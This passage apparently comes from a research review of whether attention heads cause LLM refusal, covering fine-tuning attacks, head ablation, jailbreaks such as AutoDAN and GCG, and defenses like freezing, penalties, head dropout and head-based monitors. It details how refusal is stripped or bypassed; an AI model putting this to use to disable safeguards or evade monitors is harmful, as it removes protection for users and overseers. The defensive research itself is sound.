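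Changed inputs also alter the head's queries and keys, so a frozen head may attend to different tokens. Later layers can undo what the head writes. If the head still writes 2, a later MLP block can learn to write −1.8 along the same direction, which again leaves 0.2.

A developer could protect the head's input by freezing everything before it, or by penalizing changes in the head's output on a set of harmful prompts. The penalty would discourage changes to earlier layers that shrink the input. Neither measure would stop later layers from canceling the output.

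Yan and colleagues provide some evidence that refusal can weaken while the attention of the relevant heads stays the same. They studied Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without written reasoning. When a user turns reasoning off, the prompt contains an empty reasoning section, and on harmful prompts some heads shift their strongest attention to it. Switching off these heads lowered the model's score on a refusal probe more than switching off random heads did, so the researchers call them refusal heads.

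After fine-tuning on GSM8K, these heads attended to almost the same places. For the quarter of heads that shifted most often, the share of prompts with the shift fell only 0.8%. But in the later layers, the average refusal-probe score at the blank line in the empty section fell 44%, from 0.336 to 0.188. Freezing the query and key matrices would have protected an attention pattern that fine-tuning barely changed.

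The result comes from one small model, and the attention measurements don't show whether the heads still output the same information. Yan and colleagues looked for the damage in MLP neurons. Switching off the neurons they identified as critical for safety raised the rate of harmful answers by 13 percentage points on average and lowered mathematical accuracy by 18. They conclude that safety and mathematical reasoning compete for some of the same neurons. If they are right, protecting attention heads would leave much of the problem unsolved.

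### Freezing neurons and layers

Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing other safety-critical parts of a model can preserve refusal. They ranked the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat by their importance for safety, froze the highest-ranked ones, and fine-tuned the rest on harmless Alpaca examples. The share of harmful requests that the model then answered was:

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
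|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped substantially with ten examples but had little effect with 50 or more, even when the researchers froze two thirds of the weights. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the existing safety mechanism. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026), which reviews such defenses, also notes that freezing safety-critical neurons doesn't generally prevent fine-tuning attacks.

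A 2025 method called SPPFT seemed to do better by freezing a block of middle layers that help the model distinguish malicious requests. It largely preserved refusal in its developers' tests, which used ordinary instructions and backdoor data. Lee and colleagues asked whether freezing layers this way would also withstand an attacker who trains the remaining layers on harmful requests paired with harmful answers.

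They began by locating the damage in six models from four families. After fine-tuning each model on 100 harmful examples, they ran the original and damaged models on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's entire residual stream with the original's, both while it processed the prompt and at every step of the reply. Doing this at an early layer had little effect, but beyond a certain depth it abruptly restored refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, they estimated this depth at layer 17 of 32, counting from zero. The layers above it could evidently still produce a refusal if they received the right input, so protecting the layers up to that depth looked like a promising defense.

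The researchers then froze layers 0 to 17 completely and repeated the attack on the layers above. Llama had refused 92% to 96% of the test requests before any attack, but it refused at most 1% after this one, no more than after an attack on all layers. Results in the other five models were similar. SPPFT's developers had identified specific layers in four of the models. Freezing those layers left refusal rates between 0% and 19%, no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

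The researchers located the damage with a second round of replacements. In a matched comparison on Llama, refusal returned at layer 27 or 28 instead of layer 15. It still returned at layer 15 when they froze only layers 0 to 5. Fine-tuning therefore damaged a location higher up only when it could not damage the usual one.

This is strong indirect evidence against freezing a few heads. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, all the adversarially compromised and safety-aligned heads that Yin and colleagues identified are in layers 0 to 12. Freezing layers 0 to 17 protects those heads and everything that feeds into them, so their outputs on a given prompt stay exactly the same, yet the model stops refusing. The evidence isn't conclusive, since Yin and colleagues didn't look for such heads beyond layer 12. But freezing more heads would probably not help much. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues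 left only the bottom four layers trainable, and the attack still reduced refusal to 32% or less in all six models.

Freezing had some benefits. A safety classifier judged the replies of all six models less harmful after the restricted attack than after the unrestricted one. The share of replies that contained no refusal phrase but that the classifier rated safe rose from 7% to 30%, and about two thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning. Freezing also worked against small amounts of harmful data. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, Llama still refused after training on ten harmful examples, though not after 25. When 5% of a 100-example dataset was harmful, Llama learned the intended task and still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests. When 15% was harmful, it refused 8% to 14%. A company that offers fine-tuning could use a freeze to protect customers whose data accidentally contains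 a few harmful examples.

A developer who has both the original and the damaged model can also try to reverse the damage without knowing where it is. Lee and colleagues decomposed the change in each weight matrix into independent directions and removed the two largest. After short attacks that changed only attention weights, this restored refusal to 76–100% in four models. The repair recovered 74% of the original refusal rate when the attack on Llama also changed the MLP weights, and only 35% when training lasted eight passes through the data instead of three.

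### Penalizing changes during fine-tuning

Regularization discourages certain changes without ruling them out. Liu and colleagues' defense, Surgery, is the closest existing test of regularizing attention heads, but it acts on all heads and doesn't try to identify the ones responsible for refusal.

Surgery uses attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention whatever they mean. The sink is usually the first token in the text. For each head, the researchers measure how much attention the other tokens pay to the sink, on average, in harmful requests followed by harmful answers. They subtract the same measure for harmful requests followed by refusals, and call the result the head's sink divergence, $d_h$. During fine-tuning they add a penalty to the ordinary training loss *f*:

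$$\text{loss} = f + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \max(0,\, d_h)$$

A head adds to the penalty only if its divergence is positive. With three heads at 0.04, −0.02 and 0.01, the average is (0.04 + 0 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.017. Liu and colleagues multiply this average by $\lambda = 300$, so the penalty is 5. Training can reduce the penalty by changing the heads or their inputs. The penalty is more flexible than freezing the heads because it also affects the earlier layers.

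The researchers fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples, of which 90% were GSM8K problems and 10% were harmful. The shares of unsafe answers to new harmful requests were:

| Model | No defense | Best of six other defenses | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.6% | 14.8% | 8.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.3% | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 17.2% | 11.3% |

On Llama, Surgery kept unsafe answers below 10% when the harmful share of the data doubled to 20%. It also cut them from 15.1% to 5.5% when none of the fine-tuning data was harmful. Accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, and training took about three minutes longer.

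The explanation for these results is less well supported than the results. Liu and colleagues believe that heads with positive divergence learn harmful behavior. They note that more heads have positive divergence when more of the fine-tuning data is harmful. Under one of the other defenses, however, the number rose only from 553 to 580 as the harmful share went from zero to half. They also switched off heads of each kind, but they contradict themselves about the outcome. They mostly report that switching off heads with positive divergence reduced harm, but in one passage they report that it increased harm.

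Surgery also depends on moderate training settings. With a learning rate ten times higher, 23.3% of Llama's answers were unsafe, and its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 6.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning failed similarly at that rate. The defense can work only when a provider runs the fine-tuning, since anyone training a downloaded model can leave out the penalty.

Das and colleagues' method, AlignGuard-LoRA, uses a more general penalty that acts on directions in the weights rather than on individual heads. It penalizes changes more heavily in directions to which the loss is sensitive. In their two-dimensional example, a change of 1 incurs a penalty of 9 along a sensitive direction and 1 along an insensitive one. They report that safety degrades up to 50% less than with ordinary fine-tuning. However, they calculate sensitivity from the loss on the new task, so the most protected directions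 are those that matter most for that task. They check that changes along these directions also weaken refusal, but a sensitivity measure based on refusal itself would be more natural.

### Attention Head-level Dropout

Protecting the existing heads leaves refusal dependent on them. Huang and colleagues try to remove that dependence with Attention Head-level Dropout, published in August 2025. In their experiments on Llama-2, jailbreaks lowered the combined contribution of the eight most important heads to refusal, but different attacks suppressed different heads. One attack almost completely suppressed a head in layer 12 while raising the contribution of another in layer 16. Removing the dependence might help because a defense that strengthened only one of these heads might fail against some attacks.

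During training, the method randomly switches off each head in every layer with a 50% chance, choosing a new set on each pass through a harmful example. It doubles the outputs of the remaining heads so that the average output stays the same. After training, all heads work normally.

Randomly disabling each attention head in half of the training passes pushes the model to develop backups. If refusal depended on a single head, it would fail in half of the passes, and each failure would raise the loss. If any one of five heads could produce a refusal, all five would be disabled in only one pass out of 32, or about 3%. The developer doesn't have to identify the safety heads, so the method avoids disagreements about which heads those are.

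For the safety data, Huang and colleagues collected each model's own responses to 256 harmful instructions. They also collected its responses to harmless Alpaca instructions, to preserve its ordinary behavior. They applied dropout only to the harmful instructions and gave the two losses different weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\; 0.2\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta^{\,0.5}(y \mid x)\big] \;+\; 0.8\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta^{\,0}(y \mid x)\big]$$

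Here $\pi_\theta^{\,0.5}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to response *y* when each head has a 50% chance of being silenced, and $\pi_\theta^{\,0}$ is that probability without dropout. The researchers chose a high dropout rate because refusal in these models was already concentrated in a few heads. They report that rates of 0.1 or 0.3 could cause overfitting and noticeably worsen general performance.

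They tested the result with two versions of AutoDAN and with SI-GCG, a variant of GCG. They also used an attack called "Adaptive", which searches at random for a better prompt and uses the model's output probabilities as a guide. The name refers to this search and doesn't mean that anyone redesigned the attack for the defended models. The shares of harmful responses before and after training were:

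| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | "Adaptive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 38.0% → 0.7% | 71.0% → 0% | 80.0% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100% → 0% | 100% → 1.3% | 74.0% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 100% → 0% | 100% → 2.0% | 81.0% → 0% | 100% → 2.0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 100% → 0.7% | 100% → 21.0% | 75.0% → 8.0% | 100% → 4.0% |

These are among the largest reductions that any defense based on attention heads has achieved, and they required only a small amount of safety data. Huang and colleagues found little change in general abilities or in refusals of harmless prompts. However, Qwen-2 still gave harmful responses to 21% of prompts from the stronger version of AutoDAN. They acknowledge that some weaknesses remain but don't explain why Qwen-2 kept more of them than the other models.

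They also repeated the ablation experiment from before training, in which they ranked heads by their contribution along the refusal direction and switched off the highest-ranked ones. Harmful responses now rose much more gradually as more heads were switched off. This suggests that refusal no longer depends on a few heads, although the models had been trained for almost exactly this test. Real jailbreaks may do worse than switch off a head. They may push it against refusal, as in Yin and colleagues' simulations, and a model that can refuse without that head may still fail under such an attack.

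The largest gap in the evidence is that the main results do not separate the effect of dropout from the effect of extra training on 256 harmful instructions. They compare the trained models with the originals, and the extra training could make a model more resistant to jailbreaks even with every head active. Repeating the training with the dropout rate set to zero would show how much of the improvement comes from spreading refusal over more heads.

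### Removing safety neurons during training

The newer *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) applies the same idea to MLP neurons and offers some of the missing evidence. It targets the neurons that matter most for refusal instead of silencing components at random. It finds these neurons by comparing the model's activations on pairs of prompts with nearly the same wording and structure, only one of which is harmful. The neurons whose activations differ most between the harmful and harmless prompts are candidates for removal.

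They then train the model to prefer safe responses while gradually switching off these neurons, starting with the most influential. By the end of training, all of them are off, so any refusal must come from other parts of the model. The gradual approach matters because switching them all off at once removes most of the model's refusal behavior and some of its general ability, and the model would then need more data and longer training to recover.

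Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested the method on four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. After training, attacks that find and remove safety neurons had little success, even when they removed three times as many neurons as it took to break the original model. Erasing the refusal direction also became much less effective. The models also resisted a range of ordinary jailbreak prompts, although the training data contained none, and the success rates of some attacks fell by about 90%.

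The researchers also examined models that other fine-tuning defenses had made safer, and found that refusal still depended on a small number of neurons. Extra safety training therefore doesn't automatically spread refusal across more neurons, and silencing components during training probably helps to spread it. This makes it more plausible that dropout contributes to Huang and colleagues' results, though heads and neurons may behave differently.

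It is uncertain whether refusal would survive fine-tuning better if it were spread more widely across the model. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude attacks that fine-tune the model, and Huang and colleagues tested only jailbreak prompts and ablation. Spreading refusal creates backups, which help when an attacker can disable only a few components. But fine-tuning can change every head and neuron at once, so it may weaken the backups along with the original mechanism.

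## Do the identified heads cause refusal?

Protecting a safety head is worthwhile only if the model relies on that head to refuse. Experiments have given conflicting results. Altering one head in Llama-2-7B-Chat removed most of the model's refusals, while switching off each head in turn in Qwen2.5-1.5B removed none. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how researchers choose the heads, alter them and score the replies.

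### Ships and Sahara

Zhou and colleagues rank heads by how much the model changes when they disable each one. For a single harmful request *q*, they record the probability the model gives to every possible next token *t*, disable head *h*, and record the probabilities again. The Safety Head ImPortant Score, or Ships, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{Ships}(q, h) = \sum_t p(t \mid q)\, \log \frac{p(t \mid q)}{p_{-h}(t \mid q)}$$

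A head's Ships score is zero if disabling it changes nothing. Suppose a model starts a refusal with probability 0.9 and an answer with probability 0.1. If disabling a head changes these to 0.85 and 0.15, the score is 0.01. If disabling it changes them to 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 1.76.

The score measures how much the probabilities change but not in which direction, so a head would also score highly if removing it turned the reply into nonsense. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals of different requests are so similar that any departure from them probably leads toward an answer, and they generate full replies afterwards to check this.

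To find heads that matter across many requests, they also score each head on a whole dataset. They put the last layer's activations for all the harmful requests into a matrix and use singular value decomposition to find its main patterns of variation. Then they disable the head, find the patterns again, and add up the angles between the old patterns and the new ones. Their search algorithm, Sahara, uses this score to build a group of heads:

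1. Start with an empty group.
2. Disable the current group plus one more head, and calculate the dataset score. Do this for every head in the model.
3. Add the head that gave the highest score.
4. Repeat until the group reaches the chosen size, usually no more than five.

The method needs about 6 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 850 for methods that generate replies, because it generates none. But it can miss heads that compensate for each other. If disabling either of two heads alone changes little, the search may never add either.

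Choosing a separate head for each request raised the share of harmful requests that Vicuna-7B answered from 27% to 55%, a smaller effect than in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zhou and colleagues also disabled each of Llama-2's 1,024 heads in turn. Only a few made much difference, and head 26 in layer 2 made the most. The effect of a group depended heavily on how the researchers disabled it. On one set of harmful requests, Llama-2's attack success rate rose by the following number of percentage points:

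| Change to the heads | 1 head | 3 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread their attention evenly | 63 | 72 | 66 |
| Shrink their output almost to zero | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads extract harmful features from the prompt, and that a head with even attention can't pick those features out. But the model kept refusing when the heads had almost no output, even though they couldn't pass the features on either. The researchers suggest that other parameters can take over. Alternatively, a head with even attention may interfere with refusal, because its output is still at full strength but is an average of everything it can attend to. The search also selected mostly different heads for the two operations, so the table doesn't compare two ways of disabling the same heads. When the researchers chose heads separately for each request, shrinking the output had a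 larger effect, 22 points on average.

These tests used a plain query-and-answer format instead of Llama-2's official chat format. With the official format and system prompt, the intact model answered none of the harmful requests, but spreading one head's attention evenly made it answer more than 30% of them. The head therefore also matters in more realistic conditions, though less.

### Ranking heads by what they write

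Huang and colleagues choose heads by their output. They run a harmful prompt, take what each head writes to the residual stream at the last token, $o_h$, and measure its length along the refusal direction *r*:

$$s_h = \frac{|o_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

They rank the heads separately for each prompt, zero the top *n*, and classify the reply with Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier. Across 50 harmful prompts and four models, the share of harmful replies rose substantially as *n* increased. In their published examples, zeroing 20 heads made Qwen-7B-Chat write a fake news story about a deadly virus, and zeroing 40 made Qwen2-7B-Instruct explain mail fraud. The choice of heads was consistent across prompts; in Llama-2, heads 0 and 1 in layer 12 and heads 0 and 30 in layer 16 were among the top for every prompt.

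Because the formula takes an absolute value, a head that strongly suppresses refusal ranks as high as one that promotes it equally strongly. Removing a head that suppresses refusal should make refusal more likely, so fewer heads may promote refusal than the ranking suggests. Huang and colleagues also don't compare the top heads with random ones.

Removing too many heads can make a model look safe again. As more heads were removed, Qwen-7B-Chat began to reply "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by", followed by a phrase from the request. These replies made up 0% of the total with 50 heads removed, 4% with 100, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. Huang and colleagues attribute them to confusion, but a safety classifier would label them safe, and a list of refusal phrases would count them as refusals because of the apology. A fall in harmful replies when many heads are removed is therefore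 poor evidence that refusal has recovered.

### Ablations that found no effect

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) zeroed each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one at a time. The model refused every harmful test request both before the ablations and after each one.

A faulty intervention that never reaches the model can also produce a result like this. Kwon first tried zeroing all the attention heads in one layer, but refusal stayed at 100%, so the test couldn't show whether the intervention worked. He then compared the model's raw scores for the next token before and after each change. Zeroing a single head moved the scores by a distance of about 23, and zeroing all of layer 12 moved them by about 123. These shifts show that the intervention did affect the model, even though it still refused.

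Disabling the first attention layer eliminated refusal phrases, but Kwon found that the replies were gibberish such as "silly silly noble glorious". With all attention disabled, the model produced the same meaningless string for every prompt, harmful or not. He therefore required an intervention to produce coherent harmful answers without comparable damage to replies to harmless requests. No head or layer met that standard. He also zeroed the attention layers of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium one at a time, using 16 harmful requests. Zeroing the first layer lowered refusal from 100% to 69% but also made the text less coherent, and zeroing any other layer made little difference.

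Heads chosen by where they attend can also be unnecessary for refusal. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) zeroed up to 20 heads that attended strongly to the system prompt, and this flipped at most one refusal in each of three models.

Kwon's experiments show that no single head is indispensable for refusal in one small model. He tested only single heads, whole layers and runs of consecutive layers, so a small group of heads spread over several layers could still be indispensable.

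### Groups of heads

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) found such a group in one model by swapping head activations between matched prompts. Replacing a head's activation on a sensitive prompt with its activation on the matching harmless prompt tests whether the model needs that head to respond differently to the sensitive one. The reverse swap tests whether the head alone can produce that different response.

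Frank tested Qwen3-8B on topics censored in China, and the best of ten candidates was head 17 in layer 17. Swapping it changed his measure of the response by only about 1% in one direction and 0.3% in the other, but disabling it reduced the contributions of five of the six later heads he examined. Frank calls the earlier head a gate and the later ones amplifiers. The gate adds under 1% of the model's direct push toward refusal and ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads on that measure, so ranking heads by their direct contribution would almost certainly miss it.

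He then tested harmful requests on Phi-4-mini and had people label the replies:

| Heads disabled | Requests refused, of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Top ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| 26 heads from an earlier selection | 14 |

The best evidence for reconciling the two sides comes from a test in which removing one head, or several in the same layer, did little, but removing ten across layers eliminated most refusals. Some of the drop could reflect general damage to the model, because the test had no random heads for comparison and the labels recorded only whether the model refused, not whether it gave a coherent harmful answer. The result also doesn't hold for every model, since disabling groups of heads in Gemma-2-2B lowered refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29.

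Frank also has some evidence that a single head can trigger refusal. Phi-4-mini refused none of 120 harmful requests written in a simple cipher. When he inserted the gate's activation from the plain-text version of each request, the model refused 58, according to an automated check. The same procedure produced no refusals in Qwen3-8B, even with ten heads, but that model had refused few of the plain-text prompts.

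### Why the results differ

Zeroing a head's output and pushing it in the opposite direction are different tests. Suppose a model refuses whenever the total push toward refusal is above 5, and one head contributes 1 while everything else contributes 5.5. Zeroing the head leaves 5.5, so the model still refuses. Changing its contribution to −1 leaves 4.5, so the model answers. Yin and colleagues pushed adversarially compromised heads in the opposite direction, so their result shows that these heads can defeat refusal, but not that the model needs them to refuse.

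The same example shows why a refusal rate can hide a head's contribution. Zeroing the head removed more than half of the model's margin above the threshold, but the refusal rate would still be 100%. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns about such floor and ceiling effects, as well as interventions that alter the wrong quantity. Because Kwon's model started at the ceiling, a continuous measure, such as the model's relative preference for refusal words, might have shown which ablations weakened refusal without ending it.

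Other components can also compensate for an ablated head, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that ablating one attention layer increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for single heads by comparing how much a head directly adds to the correct word's score with how much the score drops when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 but the score drops by only 0.2, other components made up the remaining 0.3.

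*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a different explanation. In the intact model, some components already oppose a head's effect in proportion to its output. If a head adds 1.0 to the score and an opposing component subtracts 0.4, their combined effect is 0.6. Removing the head also removes the opposing effect, so the score falls by 0.6 instead of 1.0. This looks like a repair of 0.4, although no other component has taken over the head's function. A true backup could keep a model refusing when a jailbreak suppresses the head, while an opposing component only makes the loss smaller than the head's own contribution.

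Kwon's null result could be due to self-repair, or the ablated heads may never have mattered. His experiment can't distinguish these explanations because he didn't measure how other heads responded to each ablation. Frank did measure this, and most of the later heads he tested contributed less after he disabled the gate, so those heads depended on the gate and did not compensate for it.

The method used to judge replies can make the measured effect too large or too small. Kwon's phrase list counted gibberish as compliance, an error he caught by reading the replies. Zhou and colleagues counted very short or repetitive replies as safe, which explains why their measured effect shrank after three heads. They also treated words such as "illegal" and "However" as signs of refusal, so their judge would miss a harmful answer that came with a disclaimer.

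Models also differ in how widely refusal is spread across their components. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured what each component of OLMo-3-7B writes at the point where the model commits to a reply. The leading head supplied 11.7% of the heads' refusal-specific contribution and the top ten supplied 45%, but it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLP blocks wrote 38% of the total. Refusal in a model organized like this should survive the loss of any one head.

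Refusal can also depend mainly on parts of a model other than attention. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examines Zamba2, which combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry information along a text in a different way. Suppressing a refusal direction in the Mamba layers had an effect of 93.3%, compared with 16.7% in the attention blocks. Ablating attention heads in such a model would miss most of what controls refusal.

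### Early, middle or late layers

The methods find heads at different depths:

| Study | How the researchers chose heads | Where they found them |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Change in the model when they disable the head | Strongest head in layer 2 of 32 (Llama-2) |
| Srivastava and Panda | Attention to the system prompt | Nine of the top 20 in layer 0 (Llama-3); spread from layer 0 to 29 (Gemma-2) |
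| Yan and colleagues | Attention to an empty reasoning section | Mostly lower layers (Qwen3-4B) |
| Huang and colleagues | Output along the refusal direction | Middle to upper layers, including 12 and 16 of 32 (Llama-2) |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Output where the model commits to a reply | Leading head in layer 16 (OLMo-3) |
| Frank | Effect of swapping activations | Gates in layer 17 (Qwen3-8B) and layer 13 (Phi-4-mini, Gemma-2-2B), with amplifiers above them |

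Model differences can't explain the whole disagreement, since Zhou and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both studied Llama-2-7B-Chat. The methods are also biased toward heads at different depths. Yin and colleagues note that the refusal direction is stable in middle layers but rarely appears in early ones. An early head can therefore score poorly on Huang and colleagues' measure even if later heads depend on its output. Disabling the head measures its indirect effects too, but it also measures any general disruption to the model, and disabling an early head can disrupt more of the layers that follow.

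Both results could be right if early heads pick out harmful content and middle heads turn it into refusal. Frank's gates and amplifiers show a similar order, although his gates are in the middle layers. One could test this by making head 26 in layer 2 of Llama-2 attend evenly across tokens and checking whether the four heads in layers 12 and 16 then contribute less to refusal.

Attention to a particular part of the prompt is the weakest basis for choosing heads, because a head may attend to the system prompt for reasons unrelated to safety. Yan and colleagues' evidence for their attention-selected heads came from a refusal probe, whereas Srivastava and Panda examined the replies themselves and found almost no change.

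### Sensing harm and causing refusal

A head can reliably indicate that a request is harmful without influencing whether the model refuses it. Wei, Huang and colleagues used probes to show that more than half of the heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat reliably indicate harmfulness, but when Zhou and colleagues disabled heads one at a time, only a few affected refusal. Most of the heads that indicate harmfulness are evidently not individually necessary for refusal.

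The heads that write refusal may also be poor places to monitor for harm. Reblitz-Richardson found that none of OLMo-3's ten leading heads simply copied information about harm. He also copied information about morality between matched requests, a few directions at a time. Copying 16 directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgment but only 24% of the effect on refusal. The model apparently holds moral information that a probe could read but refusal barely uses. He had 42 pairs of requests, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

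Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues fits this division. They replaced an aligned model's attention weights with those from before its refusal training, and the model stayed almost as safe, so refusal training must have made its important changes mostly outside the attention weights. The heads may supply information that they learned to extract in pretraining, while other components learned to respond to it by refusing.

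Kwon found that a signal that detects harmful prompts almost perfectly has some causal influence on refusal, but much less than its accuracy suggests. A probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.996. Kwon then forced replies to begin "Sure, here is", which made the model answer almost every harmful request, and added the probe's direction to the model's activations to restore refusal. The best setting restored refusal of 83% of harmful requests but also made the model refuse 40% of harmless ones. Adding the direction only while the model processed its reply was more selective, restoring refusal of 48% of harmful requests, compared with 14% for random directions.

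The defenses depend on different claims:

- **Monitors** need heads that sense harm. They can work even if those heads have no effect on refusal.
- **DETAM and SafetyLock** need heads that can increase refusal when a developer strengthens them. The model need not rely on those heads normally.
- **Freezing or penalizing changes to safety heads** needs the strongest claim, that refusal depends on those heads and the model can't easily learn a way around them.
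- **Attention Head-level Dropout** promises the most if refusal starts out concentrated in a few heads. It has less to add in a model that already spreads refusal widely.

Repairs such as ASGuard, or the removal of refusal suppression heads, depend on the targeted heads working against refusal. A rise in refusals after the repair isn't enough to establish this, because disrupting a jailbreak can by itself make a model fall back on refusing. When Kwon replaced the model's activations at the start of a jailbroken reply with the average from harmful prompts, the model refused every time, but the average from harmless prompts had the same effect. These repairs therefore need to be compared with equally large changes to other heads.

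### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would compare the selection methods on one model, with its normal chat format and the same prompts. Researchers would use each method to choose groups of, say, 1, 10 and 50 heads using one set of requests, then test them on another. They would compare each group with equally many random heads from the same layers, chosen to have outputs of similar size.

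The researchers would then swap activations in both directions. If refusal depends on the chosen heads, replacing their outputs on harmful requests with their outputs from matched harmless prompts should make the model answer. If those heads can trigger refusal, the reverse swap should make the model refuse harmless requests. Swapping keeps each head's output within the range the model normally produces, unlike zeroing or pushing it. The researchers would need to measure the model's preference for refusal before it starts to reply, and have people judge whether the replies are coherent and harmful. They would also need to record how the other heads' outputs change, to detect self-repair.

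If the chosen groups change refusal far more than the random ones while the text stays coherent, protecting those heads is a reasonable strategy, at least against attacks that don't change the weights. If probes on the chosen heads detect harm but neither swap changes refusal, the heads are useful only for monitoring.

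## Are heads a better place to monitor than whole layers or separate classifiers?

A monitor only has to detect harm, so it can read selected heads or the whole residual stream at one or more layers. A separate guard model can read the text instead.

Heads are easier to interpret, because an operator can split their scores exactly by token. Yin and colleagues focus on heads partly for this reason. They leave out MLP blocks because an equally exact calculation is difficult there. However, they acknowledge that these blocks, which hold 60–70% of a model's parameters, may also contribute to refusal. Reading heads also adds little computation, because the model computes their outputs anyway. Zheng and colleagues' detector ran 61 times faster than the one in ECSO, a defense that makes further calls to vision-language models. But a probe on a whole layer also adds little computation, so this is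 mainly an advantage over separate guard models.

The residual stream contains what every head and MLP block has written so far, so it is more complete than the outputs of selected heads. But summing these outputs can hide a signal. If one head writes 1.5 along the refusal direction and another writes −1.5, the sum is zero, while a monitor that reads the heads separately gets both values. Jailbreak text does push adversarially compromised heads and safety-aligned heads in opposite directions. A probe trained on the full residual stream can use other directions in which the two outputs don't cancel, so it may lose little information.

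Because a guard model is separate from the model it protects, text that disrupts the protected model's activations may not affect the guard, and a developer can keep the guard when the protected model changes. The drawback is the extra compute needed to run a second model.

### How many heads a detector needs

The best evidence that a few heads are enough comes from Zheng and colleagues, who varied the number of heads in their detector for image-and-text models. Accuracy on the benchmark used to choose the heads kept rising as they added more. Accuracy on VLGuard, a dataset the detector was not trained on, peaked at about 16 to 40 heads and then fell. The chosen heads also transferred far better than random ones. The researchers conclude that a small group of heads holds the model's perception of safety and that extra heads add noise.

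Overfitting could produce the same pattern. In a model such as LLaVA-1.5-7B, each head adds 128 numbers to the classifier's input, so 40 heads add 5,120. A classifier with more inputs can fit more of the peculiarities of its training benchmark, even if the extra heads carry useful information. A probe on a single layer would be a natural comparison, because that model's residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, the same as 32 heads.

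Yin and colleagues' detector averages the highest scores among its candidate components, and the best number to average varied enormously:

| Model | Candidate components | Components averaged | Share | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1,055 | 875 | 83% | 0.888 |
| Qwen-7B | 569 | 456 | 80% | 0.860 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 295 | 115 | 39% | 0.853 |
| Qwen-14B | 749 | 347 | 46% | 0.847 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 635 | 577 | 91% | 0.816 |
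| Gemma-2-27B | 952 | 38 | 4% | 0.798 |
| Llama-2-7B | 722 | 151 | 21% | 0.752 |

The researchers' figures don't support their suggestion that a small subset of candidates is sufficient. They base it on the number averaged typically being much smaller than the number of candidates, but three of the seven detectors averaged at least 80% of their candidates, and the two that averaged the smallest shares had the lowest scores. Llama-3-8B has only 1,024 heads, so its 1,055 candidates can't all be different heads. A few dozen components might still do almost as well as 875, but the detector's success doesn't show that they would.

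### Attention outputs and whole layers

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* compares attention outputs with full layer outputs in seven transformers, and makes a similar comparison in one Mamba model. The researchers ran labeled jailbreaks and harmless prompts through each model. At each layer, they reduced the activations for each prompt to 20 numbers using tensor decomposition, which finds patterns shared across prompts, token positions and activation dimensions. They then trained a small classifier on those numbers.

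Both sources gave high F1 scores from the early layers onward, so the test doesn't clearly favor either. The test may have been too easy, since most of the jailbreaks were role-plays or explicit instructions to ignore the rules, and none came from an automated attack such as GCG. The classifiers also worked on base models that had no refusal training, so they may have learned to recognize the style of a jailbreak prompt.

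A second experiment did find a difference. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B without its refusal training, the researchers skipped any layer whose classifier put the probability of a jailbreak above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, while skipping only the attention outputs stopped 61. The researchers conclude that layer outputs capture more of the computation behind a jailbreak than attention outputs do.

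However, skipping a whole layer also removes its MLP block, and the researchers counted incoherent replies to jailbreaks as successful defenses, so some of the advantage may come from damaging the model more. The model still answered 94 of 100 harmless prompts normally, but the system skips layers only when it flags a prompt as a likely jailbreak, so this result doesn't rule out such damage. The experiment also treats each layer's attention output as a whole, so it can't show how well a few selected heads would do.

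### Comparisons with guard models

Yin and colleagues compared their detector with guard models on ten datasets. On six of the seven models they tested, the detector scored below both WildGuard (0.880) and Qwen3Guard (0.877), reaching only 0.752 on Llama-2-7B. Its best score was 0.888 on Llama-3-8B, slightly above those two guard models and far above two versions of Llama Guard (0.599 and 0.666).

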